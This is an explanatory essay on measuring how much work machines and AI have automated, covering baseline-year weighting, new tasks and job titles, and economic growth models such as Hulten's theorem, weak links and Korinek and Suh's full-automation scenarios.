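Weiss (1992), in *U.S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, estimates that 74.4% of the US labor force worked in farming in 1800. Stanley Lebergott's older estimate was higher, at 83.3%, partly because he thought more of the enslaved population worked in farming. Both figures include enslaved people, who earned no wages, so a wage-weighted share for 1800 would leave out their work.

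In 1820, according to Historical Statistics of the United States, an acre of wheat took 50 to 60 hours of labor and yielded 20 bushels, so 100 bushels took 250 to 300 hours. By 1965, 100 bushels took 5 hours, according to *Productivity of Agriculture Has Continuously Improved* (2014), an article in the trade magazine Farm Equipment. Labor per bushel fell by about 98%. Higher yields explain little of this drop, since labor per acre fell by about 97%.

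Suppose that machines have taken over 98% of the farm work of 1800 and do no other work. Farming made up 74.4% of employment in 1800, so with that year's employment weights the automated share is 98% × 74.4%, or 73%. On-farm jobs made up only 1.2% of US employment in 2022 (Kassel, 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*), and with that weight the automated share is about 1.2%. If farming is instead weighted by its share of GDP in 2023, from USDA's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, the automated share is about 0.8%.

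The 98% saving is probably too high for farming as a whole. Cotton took much longer to mechanize than wheat, and some of the work has moved to factories that make tractors and fertilizer. But even if the saving were only 80%, the share automated would be 60% using the weights of 1800.

The two calculations use the same score a for each task i, and differ only in the weights w:

old-basket share = Σ wᵢ(1800) × aᵢ(now) / Σ wᵢ(1800)

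current-basket share = Σ wᵢ(now) × aᵢ(now) / Σ wᵢ(now)

The word "basket" comes from price indices, which raise the same problem. Suppose a household spends $80 on bread and $20 on haircuts. Then machines take over baking, and the price of bread falls by 90% while the price of haircuts stays the same. The household's old basket now costs $28 instead of $100, so prices have fallen by 72% by that measure. But the household now spends its $100 differently, with $10 going on bread and $90 on haircuts. This new basket would have cost $190 at the old prices, which means a fall of only 47%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the change in the cost of what the household used to buy, and the second measures the change for what it buys now.

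The automated share of the household's spending differs even more. Machines make the bread and people cut the hair, so the share is 80% using the old basket and 10% using the new one.

The gap arises because bread became cheap and the household didn't want much more of it. It buys 25% more bread, but would have to buy ten times as much to keep spending $80. Most automated work seems to end up with a smaller share of spending, and even computers now account for a smaller share of business income than in 2000. Exceptions tend to come early. Weber notes that the cotton gin, which mechanized separating fiber from seeds, at first increased the demand for cotton and the sale of enslaved people to grow it.

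Employment weights shrink even faster than spending weights because they count only people's time. A fully automated task, such as invoice checking in the accounts office, has a weight of zero. Farming still has a weight of 1.2% only because the calculation treats it as a single item, and some people still work in farming.

### An argument about OpenAI's charter

In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a pseudonymous user of the online forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI's definition of AGI had been "painfully vague" about what counts as most work (ParrotRobot, 2025). More than half of people in England used to work in agriculture, but it would make no sense to say that farm machines now outperform humans at most valuable work, because they don't produce half of today's economic value. On the reading ParrotRobot preferred, AI would count as AGI only if it could still do more than half of the valuable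 work after the economy had adjusted. AI would then earn more than half of GDP, and workers much less than half.

A user called robo replied that value as measured today is more informative. In robo's example, someone in 1800 asks a person in 2025 how much of the economy is devoted to mechanized farming, and how much to top hats. Both answers are tiny numbers, so the person in 1800 concludes that neither will matter much to humanity.

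Weights from 1800 would have prevented this mistake. In 1800, farming employed three quarters of workers and hat-making very few, so the share calculated with those weights is large for harvesters and negligible for top hats. The caller could also have checked how many people still worked on farms in 2025, which was about one worker in 80.

robo's other example is about the future. AI remote workers might become so cheap that nobody bothers to charge for them, while human hands are still valuable. If office work accounts for half of today's pay, AI would have automated 50% of work by today's weights. Once the economy had adjusted, almost all spending would go on physical work, and AI's share could be a few percent even though every office job had gone.

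ParrotRobot answered that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI, because AI still couldn't do most of what they did all day. That is hard to believe for the first few years, when millions of former office workers would remember their old jobs, but it may well be true of their grandchildren.

ParrotRobot's best argument was that if a milestone uses today's task weights, half of today's tasks might be automated slowly, over 50 years, through technology much like what already exists. This would be ordinary economic growth. People would feel that they had gradually written more software, not that AGI had arrived.

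Old weights alone don't distinguish this slow scenario from a sudden change, but adding a deadline, as in "half of today's work by 2035", excludes the slow scenario without changing any weights. Measuring after the economy has adjusted would exclude it too, but it would also exclude robo's cheap remote workers, who would transform most people's lives. Today's weights with a deadline are therefore the better choice for a milestone meant to warn of disruption. ParrotRobot's measure is better for showing whether people are still needed for most of what the economy values at the time.

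### What machines have taken over since 1950

Jones and Tonetti have estimated an automated share with a fixed baseline for several decades of US history. To search the literature on each industry, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model tool that looks up sources and writes a report. They had considered hiring research assistants, but this would have been a huge job and the assistants might have judged tasks differently.

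For the car industry, for example, they first asked the model to list 100 essential tasks, such as engine assembly and windshield installation. Each had to be something that people could do, and that the industry did both in 1950 and today. They told the model not to leave out work that is now fully mechanized, such as exterior painting. The model then estimated what percentage of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017. The automated share for each year is the simple average across tasks.

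For the whole US private business sector, the shares were:

| Year | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

Among individual industries, the most recent shares range from about half in retail to more than 85% in computers and electronics.

On these figures, machines took over an average of 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. At that pace, they would take over about 57% of the tasks people still do in 50 years. ParrotRobot's slow scenario is therefore plausible, since it roughly matches the pace of automation since 1950.

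In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate the key "weak link" in their results. The March version is still preliminary, and they plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. In the instructions for the car industry, for example, they ask the model to consider what fraction of *farms* have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the instructions for agriculture.

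The list of tasks also leaves out work that was done in 1950 but has since disappeared, such as filing carbon copies, and kinds of work that did not exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti think of a task as something people have always needed to do, such as tilling the soil, while the method changes from hand tools to an ox and plow to a tractor guided by GPS.

The series also contains little evidence about recent AI. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that the underlying data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. It argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that this broke the long-run trend. The series ends too early to confirm or refute that, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

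Agriculture shows how much the measure matters even when the baseline is in the past. Jones and Tonetti put the share of farming tasks automated in 1950 at less than half. According to Farm Equipment, 100 bushels of wheat took 6.5 hours of labor by 1955, about 98% less than in 1820. Some of the difference is due to the crop, since 100 pounds of cotton still took 42 hours in 1945, but the weights probably account for most of it. Reaping and threshing by hand took a great many hours in 1820, but they count as only two of a hundred or so tasks on a list with equal weights.

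Davidson's estimate that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks dates from 2023, the same year as Jones and Tonetti's 81%. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti count all the tasks, physical or cognitive, that machines of any kind have taken over from a list that goes back to 1950, whereas Davidson counts only what AI could take over from the people who were doing cognitive work in 2020.

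### Three possible fixes

To avoid setting a milestone that machines such as the combine harvester have already met, a definition can use a recent baseline year, update the baseline every year, or count only automation by AI. These options differ in how they treat older software. Suppose a company bought a payroll program in 1985 and an invoice-checking program in 2022, and each completely replaced the people doing the work. The table shows which of these programs would count towards the share of work automated under each option.

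| Baseline and type of machine | Payroll program (1985) | Invoice program (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950, any machine | Counts | Counts |
| 2020, any machine | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Previous year, any machine | Counts in 1985 only | Counts in 2022 only |
| 2020, AI only | Doesn't count | Counts if the program is AI |

Davidson weights tasks by what people were paid to do them in 2020. Work that payroll programs and harvesters had taken over long before then is therefore left out of both the numerator and the denominator. A fixed year also lets people compare forecasts made at different times. 2020 was a slightly awkward choice because the pandemic had closed restaurants and grounded planes, but Davidson's weights are too rough for this to matter much.

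The invoice program is a harder case for his test. Checking invoices keeps its 2020 weight, and AI could probably do it. But the test also requires that switching to AI be profitable, which it may not be for a company that already has a cheap program. AI could then fail the test on this task because older technology had already automated it.

A stated baseline year also goes out of date. In 2050, the share of 2020's work that has been automated will be about as informative as the share of 1996's work that has been automated is now.

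A baseline that moves every year measures how much of the previous year's human work machines have since taken over. Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% is a figure of this kind. It is good for detecting acceleration, and in their data the rate for the software industry rose substantially over time. But it can't be used directly for a large milestone, because reaching 50% would require machines to take over half of all human work in a single year.

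The solution is to link the years together, as statisticians do with chained price indices. People did 67% of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list in 1950. If they lose 1.7% of what they have left every year for 73 years, the remaining share is:

67% × (1 − 0.017)⁷³ ≈ 19%

This matches the 81% that machines did in 2023. A small annual rate and a large total can therefore describe the same history, and a reader who sees only one of them will be misled.

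Counting only automation by AI would exclude older machines such as harvesters, but it doesn't work with an old baseline. If machines had already taken over 81% of the 1950 list by 2023, hardly any of it through AI, then AI can take over at most about 19% from people. It could replace every remaining worker and still miss a 50% milestone. The analyst could also credit AI with work it takes over from older machines, but then the share would no longer measure the effect on people.

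It is also unclear which machines count as AI. In 1955 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Weber points out that nearly all computing meets definitions like this, including the electronic computers that replaced people who did calculations for a living. But people often stop calling something AI once it works. Reading printed text was a classic AI problem until programs could do it reliably, and now people see it as ordinary software. If analysts keep removing solved problems from the category, the share of work automated by AI could fall even as machines do more of the work.

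Weber prefers to look at which human roles a technology replaces rather than how it works, and bets that most people who lost their jobs to machines cared little whether the machine was a loom or a computer. It therefore makes sense for a milestone about displacement to count automation by any kind of machine since a recent, stated year. A milestone about progress in AI needs to count only automation by AI, using a list of qualifying systems drawn up before anyone knows which of them will succeed.

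## New tasks and the changing total

Using a baseline year fixes the task list, but people keep finding new kinds of work. Nobody repaired computers or designed circuit layouts in 1900. If the list is updated to include new work, machines can take over more tasks without the automated share rising.

### Displacement and reinstatement

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) order all the tasks in the economy by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do the tasks up to a certain point, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point forward, so machines take over tasks from people, which the paper calls displacement. Inventors and firms also add new tasks at the far end, where people have the biggest advantage. This creates demand for labor, which the paper calls reinstatement. The model keeps the total number of tasks constant, so each new task replaces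 the oldest one.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and machines do the first 40. Every ten years, machines take over ten more, ten new tasks appear for people, and the ten oldest disappear.

| Time | Current list | Tasks machines do | Share of current list | Share of original list taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–100 | 1–40 | 40% | 40% |
| After 10 years | 11–110 | 11–50 | 40% | 50% |
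| After 60 years | 61–160 | 61–100 | 40% | 100% |

After 60 years, machines do every task people did at the start, but people still do 60 tasks, all of them new. A forecaster using the original list would report full automation, while one using the current list would report no change.

The steady 40% depends on old tasks disappearing. If they stayed on the list, machines would do 50 of 110 tasks after ten years, or 45%. Holding the share at 40% would then require 25 new tasks for every ten that machines take over.

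In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, new tasks for workers always raise their wages. A better tool may not: a better drill can lower a worker's wage if customers don't want much more drilling. Across the same 500 groups of US workers, 10% more new tasks for a group raised its relative wages by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. The effect on hours is about three times as large as that of losing 10% of tasks to automation.

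### New job titles since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses US census records to identify new kinds of work. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and staff match each answer to an index of roughly 35,000 occupation titles. When staff keep seeing a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded mere rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when the index already had "software developer". The new titles included airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, fingernail technician in 2000 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018.

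Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that the index had added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

Many new titles describe a new specialty within old work, or a niche that has grown, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that 60% of work was unknown in 1940. People worked as sommeliers long before "Sommelier" joined the index in 2010, but there were too few of them to need an entry. The index can also lag by decades. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in 1900 and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, 40 years before airplane designers got their own entry.

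The 60% is also a rough estimate because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method assumes that 5% of its workers hold them. A follow-up paper, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), counts workers in new titles directly, using people's confidential written answers from 2011 to 2023. It finds 18.3% of workers in titles added since 1970, while the older method gives about a third. The direct count is probably a little low, since it treats doubtful matches as old work. The 60% is probably too high, but perhaps by a smaller proportion than the older method's third, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers.

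Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation to find out what produces new titles. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's job titles, which indicate what its workers produce. Augmentation means technology that makes workers' output better or more varied. For example, they linked an automatic mail-processing machine to the tasks of mail handlers, and a method of strengthening fingernails to the titles of beauty workers. A patent could count as both. Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automation patents did not predict new titles once the researchers accounted for augmentation.

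The balance changed after 1980. Before then, many new titles were in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most have been in well-paid professions, followed by low-paid services. The effects of technology on employment also became less favorable to workers:

| Effect on an occupation's employment, per decade | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more augmentation patents | +0.5% | +0.3% |
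| 10% more automation patents | −0.3% | −0.5% |

The −0.3% is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Autor and colleagues think their measures are too new to settle whether automation has sped up relative to augmentation. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar pattern in industry data, with faster displacement and weaker reinstatement over the three decades before their study. Neither study measures the share of all tasks that has been automated. Autor and colleagues could count new work but not the work that disappeared, because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove job titles that have died out.

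### New work from AI

There is little evidence about new work created by recent AI. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the census index in 2000, but the latest edition that Autor and colleagues could use dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that studies of AI and hiring concentrate on existing occupations because only those have data.

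Data on total employment don't fill the gap, because they count jobs and miss new tasks that people take on under an old title. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports fairly stable employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also reports that firms that adopted AI products for businesses employed 10% more people two years later, though this may be because growing firms are more likely to buy such products. Autor and colleagues suggest in their follow-up that researchers could look for new specialties in what people write about their jobs, without waiting for the index to include them.

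### One task or two?

Jones and Tonetti allow no new tasks. In their model, a guided tractor is only a new "procedure" for the old task of tilling. A better procedure raises the productivity of machines or people at that task, and firms use whichever procedure is cheapest. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, also has a fixed set of tasks.

Jones and Tonetti chose this approach because every task in their model is essential. If a product requires ten one-hour tasks, a hundred hours of work yields ten products. Adding an eleventh essential one-hour task reduces that to about nine. New tasks could therefore easily make the economy poorer, which doesn't fit the reasons people invent things. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version in which people invent new products that require their own tasks. It was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. But it seems closer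 to how new work arises, since air traffic control is essential to flying but not to farming.

The automated share can depend on whether one counts tasks or procedures. Suppose people on a farm do four tasks by hand: tilling, sowing, weeding and milking. The farmer then buys a guided tractor for tilling, but someone still has to sit in the cab and watch it.

| How the analyst treats tilling | Automated tasks | Share |
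|---|---|---|
| One task, which a machine now does | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Two tasks, tilling by hand and minding the tractor | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Two tasks, but tilling by hand is obsolete and leaves the list | 0 of 4 | 0% |

If the tractor needed nobody in the cab, the share in the last row would also be 25%. The disagreement about that row is whether the person in the cab is doing a new job or what remains of an old one.

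It makes sense to count digging and minding a tractor as one task when measuring how farms produce food, because the soil has to be tilled either way. Counting them as two is better for measuring what happens to workers if they take different skills. Autor and colleagues count a job title as new if it adds a specialization, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement. A solar photovoltaic electrician does new work by their definition, but Jones and Tonetti could treat the same job as a new procedure for supplying power.

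Jones and Tonetti's list leaves out work that is new since 1950, so machines can do 81% of the tasks on it while 60% of workers have new job titles. If machines did 81 of the 100 tasks on a list and an analyst added 100 new tasks, all done by people, the automated share would fall to 40.5%.

### Work with no human predecessor

AI does some tasks that were never part of anyone's job. Suppose the accounts office from the earlier example has its AI recheck 10,000 old invoices a week for signs of fraud. At three minutes per invoice, people would need 500 hours a week to do this, which would cost $10,000 at $20 an hour. The office never paid anyone to do it, so it isn't on the original task list. Adding it to the list wouldn't change a share weighted by hours or wages, because nobody spends time on it or is paid for it.

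It makes more sense to weight the rechecking by what a customer would pay for it than by what people would have charged to do it. Otherwise AI could reach any milestone by doing enormous amounts of nearly worthless work. If the office would pay at most $50 a week for the rechecking, AI's share of the office's work rises only from 40% to 42%. With a weight of $10,000, which is what people would have charged, the share would rise to 94%.

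Researchers have little data on new tasks done by machines. Autor and colleagues think automation may well create such tasks, but they have no way to measure them. A milestone about displacement can leave these tasks out, because they take no work away from anyone, but the omission is serious if the milestone is meant to show how much AI matters. If AI reread every patient's medical records every night and caught diseases years earlier, medicine would change enormously, but the share of 2020's tasks that AI had taken over might hardly change.

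### Can new tasks keep the share below 100%?

People have found new work throughout the history of automation, which suggests that machines may never do all work. This argument holds only if the total includes new tasks, since machines can reach 100% of a fixed list of tasks.

The argument also assumes that new kinds of work will keep appearing, which seems safe. In 1950, 7.2% of workers had job titles introduced in the previous two decades. Autor and colleagues note that this is roughly the same pace as 18.3% over five decades, although new titles don't gain workers at a steady rate. By their classification, about two thirds of recent employment in new work is in titles that didn't come from new technology, such as conference planner and drama therapist, but from other sources such as changing tastes or rising incomes.

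The assumption that people will always start out better than machines at new tasks is less safe. In the past, engineers usually had to build or program a machine for each job, while a person could learn the job from a colleague. AI that could learn any task as quickly and cheaply as a person would remove this advantage. Suppose AI could do every new task from the first day in the economy of 100 tasks. Machines would then do 50 of the 100 tasks on the current list after ten years and all 100 after 60 years, even though new tasks would keep appearing.

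Even if people do start with an advantage, it has to last. When new tasks appear at a steady rate:

tasks people do = new tasks per year × years each task stays with people

In the example, one new task appears each year and people do it for 60 years before machines take it over, so people do 60 tasks at any given time. If machines took over each task after only six years, people would do six tasks and machines would do 94. For people to keep doing 60 tasks, ten new ones would have to appear each year.

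How long people keep new tasks is hard to measure. Autor and colleagues found that workers with job titles introduced from 2000 to 2018 earned about 5% more than comparable workers in jobs that existed by 1970. The premium was under 2% for titles from 1980 to 2000, and it had vanished for those from the 1970s. This suggests that new skills stop being scarce within a few decades, but it doesn't show whether more people learn them or demand for them falls. Automation is one possible cause. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, David Autor says that new expertise "itself gets automated."

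The opposing view, which the economist Daniel Susskind calls task encroachment, is that machines take over an ever larger set of tasks until labor's share of income approaches zero. Autor and colleagues object that, without new work, this theory predicts a mostly falling labor share and an ever narrower range of jobs for people. But labor's share has both risen and fallen over the decades, and the range of jobs has widened. This is good evidence that new work offset automation by machines that could each do only a few things, but much weaker evidence about AI that could learn anything, because no such machine existed in the period they studied.

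If AI could learn every new task immediately, the share of tasks it could do, leaving aside services that customers insist on getting from a person, would stay at 100% however many tasks people invented. The share it actually did might still be lower. If there weren't enough chips to run AI for everything, firms would use them where they were most valuable and pay people to do the rest. People would have that work because chips were scarce, and inventing new tasks would not protect it once there were enough.

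## From the share automated to economic output

If AI takes over 10% of tasks, economic output could rise by half a percent or by more than 10%, depending on how much cheaper the AI is than the workers it displaces, what those workers do next, and how much the economy depends on the other 90% of tasks. Economists estimate the effect with a production function, an equation that relates total output to how much of each task people and machines do.

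### How tasks combine

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from Zeira's 1998 model. Output is the amounts of all the tasks multiplied together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance:

Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

A is the general level of technology, and the powers add up to 1. Workers do each task until someone automates it, and then machines do it. If the automated tasks have a combined importance of α, the equation simplifies to:

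Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, such as machines and software, and L is labor. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year when α is a third and by 10% when α is 90%.

Automation should therefore have made growth faster and faster, but after 150 years of it, US income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to new tasks appearing as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead changed how tasks combine in their model.

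The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose cooking and serving matter equally to a restaurant, and it does more cooking but the same amount of serving.

| Elasticity | Gain from twice as much cooking | Gain from unlimited cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.3 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |

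Zeira's equation has an elasticity of 1. When the elasticity is lower, every task is essential, and even unlimited cooking leaves output finite because someone still has to carry the plates. Serving has become the weak link. For n equally important tasks, the equation is:

Y = [(X₁^r + X₂^r + … + Xₙ^r) / n]^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

When the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that machines do well become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, as bread did for the household in the earlier example. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, because the slowly improving parts of the economy account for more and more of its costs. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady even as the automated share approaches 100%. This pattern fits the historical record much better than Zeira's version.

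### Small changes and Hulten's theorem

For small improvements, nobody needs to know the elasticity. Hulten's theorem gives the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined:

productivity gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this formula to estimate AI's effect over ten years. He started with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings, which implied that tasks worth 19.9% of GDP were exposed to AI. Svanberg and colleagues had found that 23% of vision work was worth automating, and he applied that share to all exposed tasks, which left 4.6% of GDP. He estimated from experiments with AI assistants that AI would cut labor costs by 27%, and labor made up 57% of the cost of the tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and 57% gives a productivity gain of about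 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

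The exposure figure makes the largest difference, tripling the estimate. The profitability figure roughly doubles it, and the cost saving raises it by half. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, not their tasks. That study didn't measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume the GDP share would be similar.

Aghion and Bunel's case against the 23% is stronger. That figure is based on the cost of computer vision at the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. About half of the work becomes profitable to automate within the decade if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. Across all the values that Aghion and Bunel considered plausible, the annual gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points.

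They separately estimated from history that AI would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Electricity raised Europe's growth by 1.3 points in the 1920s, and computing raised America's by 0.8 points from the mid-1990s. The estimate assumes that AI will resemble these two technologies, which are famous because they raised growth.

A more recent estimate has an even higher upper end. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same framework to usage data from its model Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

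AI progress has made three of Acemoglu's four inputs outdated. The exposure ratings were based on a model that could take in about 2,000 words, the profitability figure on the assumption that most firms would need specially trained vision systems, and the cost savings on early assistants that drafted text or suggested replies to customers. In 2026 Jones cited Claude Opus 4.5, which had beaten every human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu's low forecast could still come true, but slow adoption would be a more likely reason than weak AI. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI on productivity.

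*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu dismisses, without good arguments, two other ways AI could raise output. AI could create new tasks, or it could improve work that machines already do, for instance by replacing expensive quality-control machinery with a camera and a trained model. Jones and Tonetti's work on past automation supports the point about machines. In their model, firms automate a task when a machine costs exactly as much as a worker, so they gain nothing at first and benefit only as the machine keeps improving.

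The formula can't describe very large changes. If AI could do all human work for free, the first three inputs would each be 100% and the formula would give a gain of 57%. But in that economy, adding machines could keep raising output without more workers, and the formula leaves this out.

### When a share of tasks becomes unlimited

To see what a large share means, suppose workers do all the tasks in an economy, every task is equally important, and each gets the same amount of labor. Let the amount of each task done, and so total output, equal 1. AI then makes a share b of the tasks unlimited and free.

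When e is below 1, r is negative, so Xʳ falls to zero as X grows without limit. The automated tasks therefore drop out of the sum, and only the share 1 − b that people still do is left:

Y = [(1 − b) × Xʳ]^(1/r) = X × (1/(1 − b))^(e/(1−e))

X is now the amount of each remaining task. If the displaced workers stay idle, X is still 1, and output rises by the factor:

(1/(1 − b))^(e/(1−e))

If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the same labor is concentrated on fewer tasks, and X rises to 1/(1 − b). Output then rises by the factor:

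(1/(1 − b))^(1/(1−e))

With an elasticity of 0.3, the two factors are:

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

At 90% automation, the result differs tenfold depending on what the displaced workers do. The actual result would probably fall between the two columns, since an office worker can't become a nurse or an electrician overnight and may never be as good at the new job. Both columns also assume that automated tasks cost nothing to perform, though AI needs chips and electricity.

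Jones and Tonetti apply the idle-worker formula to the actual economy, replacing b with the affected tasks' share of GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP (half of labor's two-thirds share), would raise output by 18% (the formula gives closer to 19%). If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human work and did it equally well, the same model would give a gain of about 48%.

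These results depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti show that unlimited cognitive work raises output by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples it with 0.75. They chose 0.3 because a review of many studies found that value for substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Other studies they cite found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Substitution between tasks should be harder than these figures suggest, since they also reflect firms' freedom to move a task from workers to machines.

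Computers provide further evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about the past, but nobody has observed an economy in which most cognitive work is free. The calculation also leaves out new products that people would invent with unlimited software.

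### Growth since 1950, and two futures

Jones and Tonetti also asked how much US productivity would have grown if machines had never taken over any task that people were still doing in 1950. In this scenario, machines keep getting better at the third of tasks they already did, and people improve at their usual rate. The machines' improvement matters less and less because the human tasks limit output. By 2023, capital's share of income has fallen almost to zero, compared with 42% in reality. Productivity growth is about 1 percentage point lower than the actual 1.2% a year, a fall of 87% when calculated from unrounded figures.

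The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. It also relies on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum loss from freezing automation would be close to zero. When Jones and Tonetti presented an earlier version in February 2026, their answer was "around half", according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

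Jones and Tonetti use the same model for their forecasts. In it, automation raises output, the extra output funds more research, and research improves the machines, which makes more automation worthwhile. They simulate two futures, one in which machines improve as they have across US private business and one in which all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past pattern continues | Everything improves like computers |
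|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a mathematical result rather than a prediction, and it shows only that the model must break down before income becomes infinite. The figures are still changing. The table comes from the March 2026 version, but Jones's slides from May show growth reaching 13% in the faster scenario. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* dates that growth rate to 2040 and notes that the newer version uses an elasticity of 0.2.

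Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's work to support the claim in its title. That claim fits the scenario in which past trends continue. In the other scenario, growth reaches several times its long-run average within 15 years, even with strong weak-link effects.

For each scenario, Jones and Tonetti also vary whether the automated share reaches 100%, approaches it without ever reaching it, or stops short because people must always do some tasks. If the past pattern continues, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task, and eventually falls to 0.5% a year if a few tasks always need people. Jones concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

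### Why some models explode

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

If human tasks can be unlimitedly complex, some always remain for people. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated in each period, and growth continues at about the pace of the past century. But the human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a limit to how complex a task people can do. Once AI reaches that limit, the automated share is 100%. Korinek and Suh simulate reaching full automation within 20 years and within five, and find growth about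 ten times as fast as in business as usual, especially in the five-year case. Wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation.

Full automation makes such a difference because workers no longer limit what an extra machine can add. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output, has $2.50 of capital for every $1 of annual output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If machines do all the work, capital and output both grow at:

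20% / 2.5 − 5% = 3% a year

If machines become twice as productive, the country needs only $1.25 of capital for the same output, and growth rises to 11%. If their productivity doubles again, growth rises to 27%. This acceleration can't continue while people still do essential tasks, because each additional machine adds less than the one before.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement about growth largely to weak links. Yet Korinek and Suh also assume that every task is essential, with an elasticity below 1. The sharper disagreement is over whether and when the last human tasks will disappear. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from 70 years in which machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Korinek and Suh base their 20-year and five-year scenarios on a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Those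 scenarios show what would follow from such timing, not that the timing is likely.

The speed of automation can matter even if the share never quite reaches 100%. Jones and Tonetti give a rough test for whether growth will eventually explode in that case:

(people's own improvement + automation rate / (1 − e)) / current growth rate > 1

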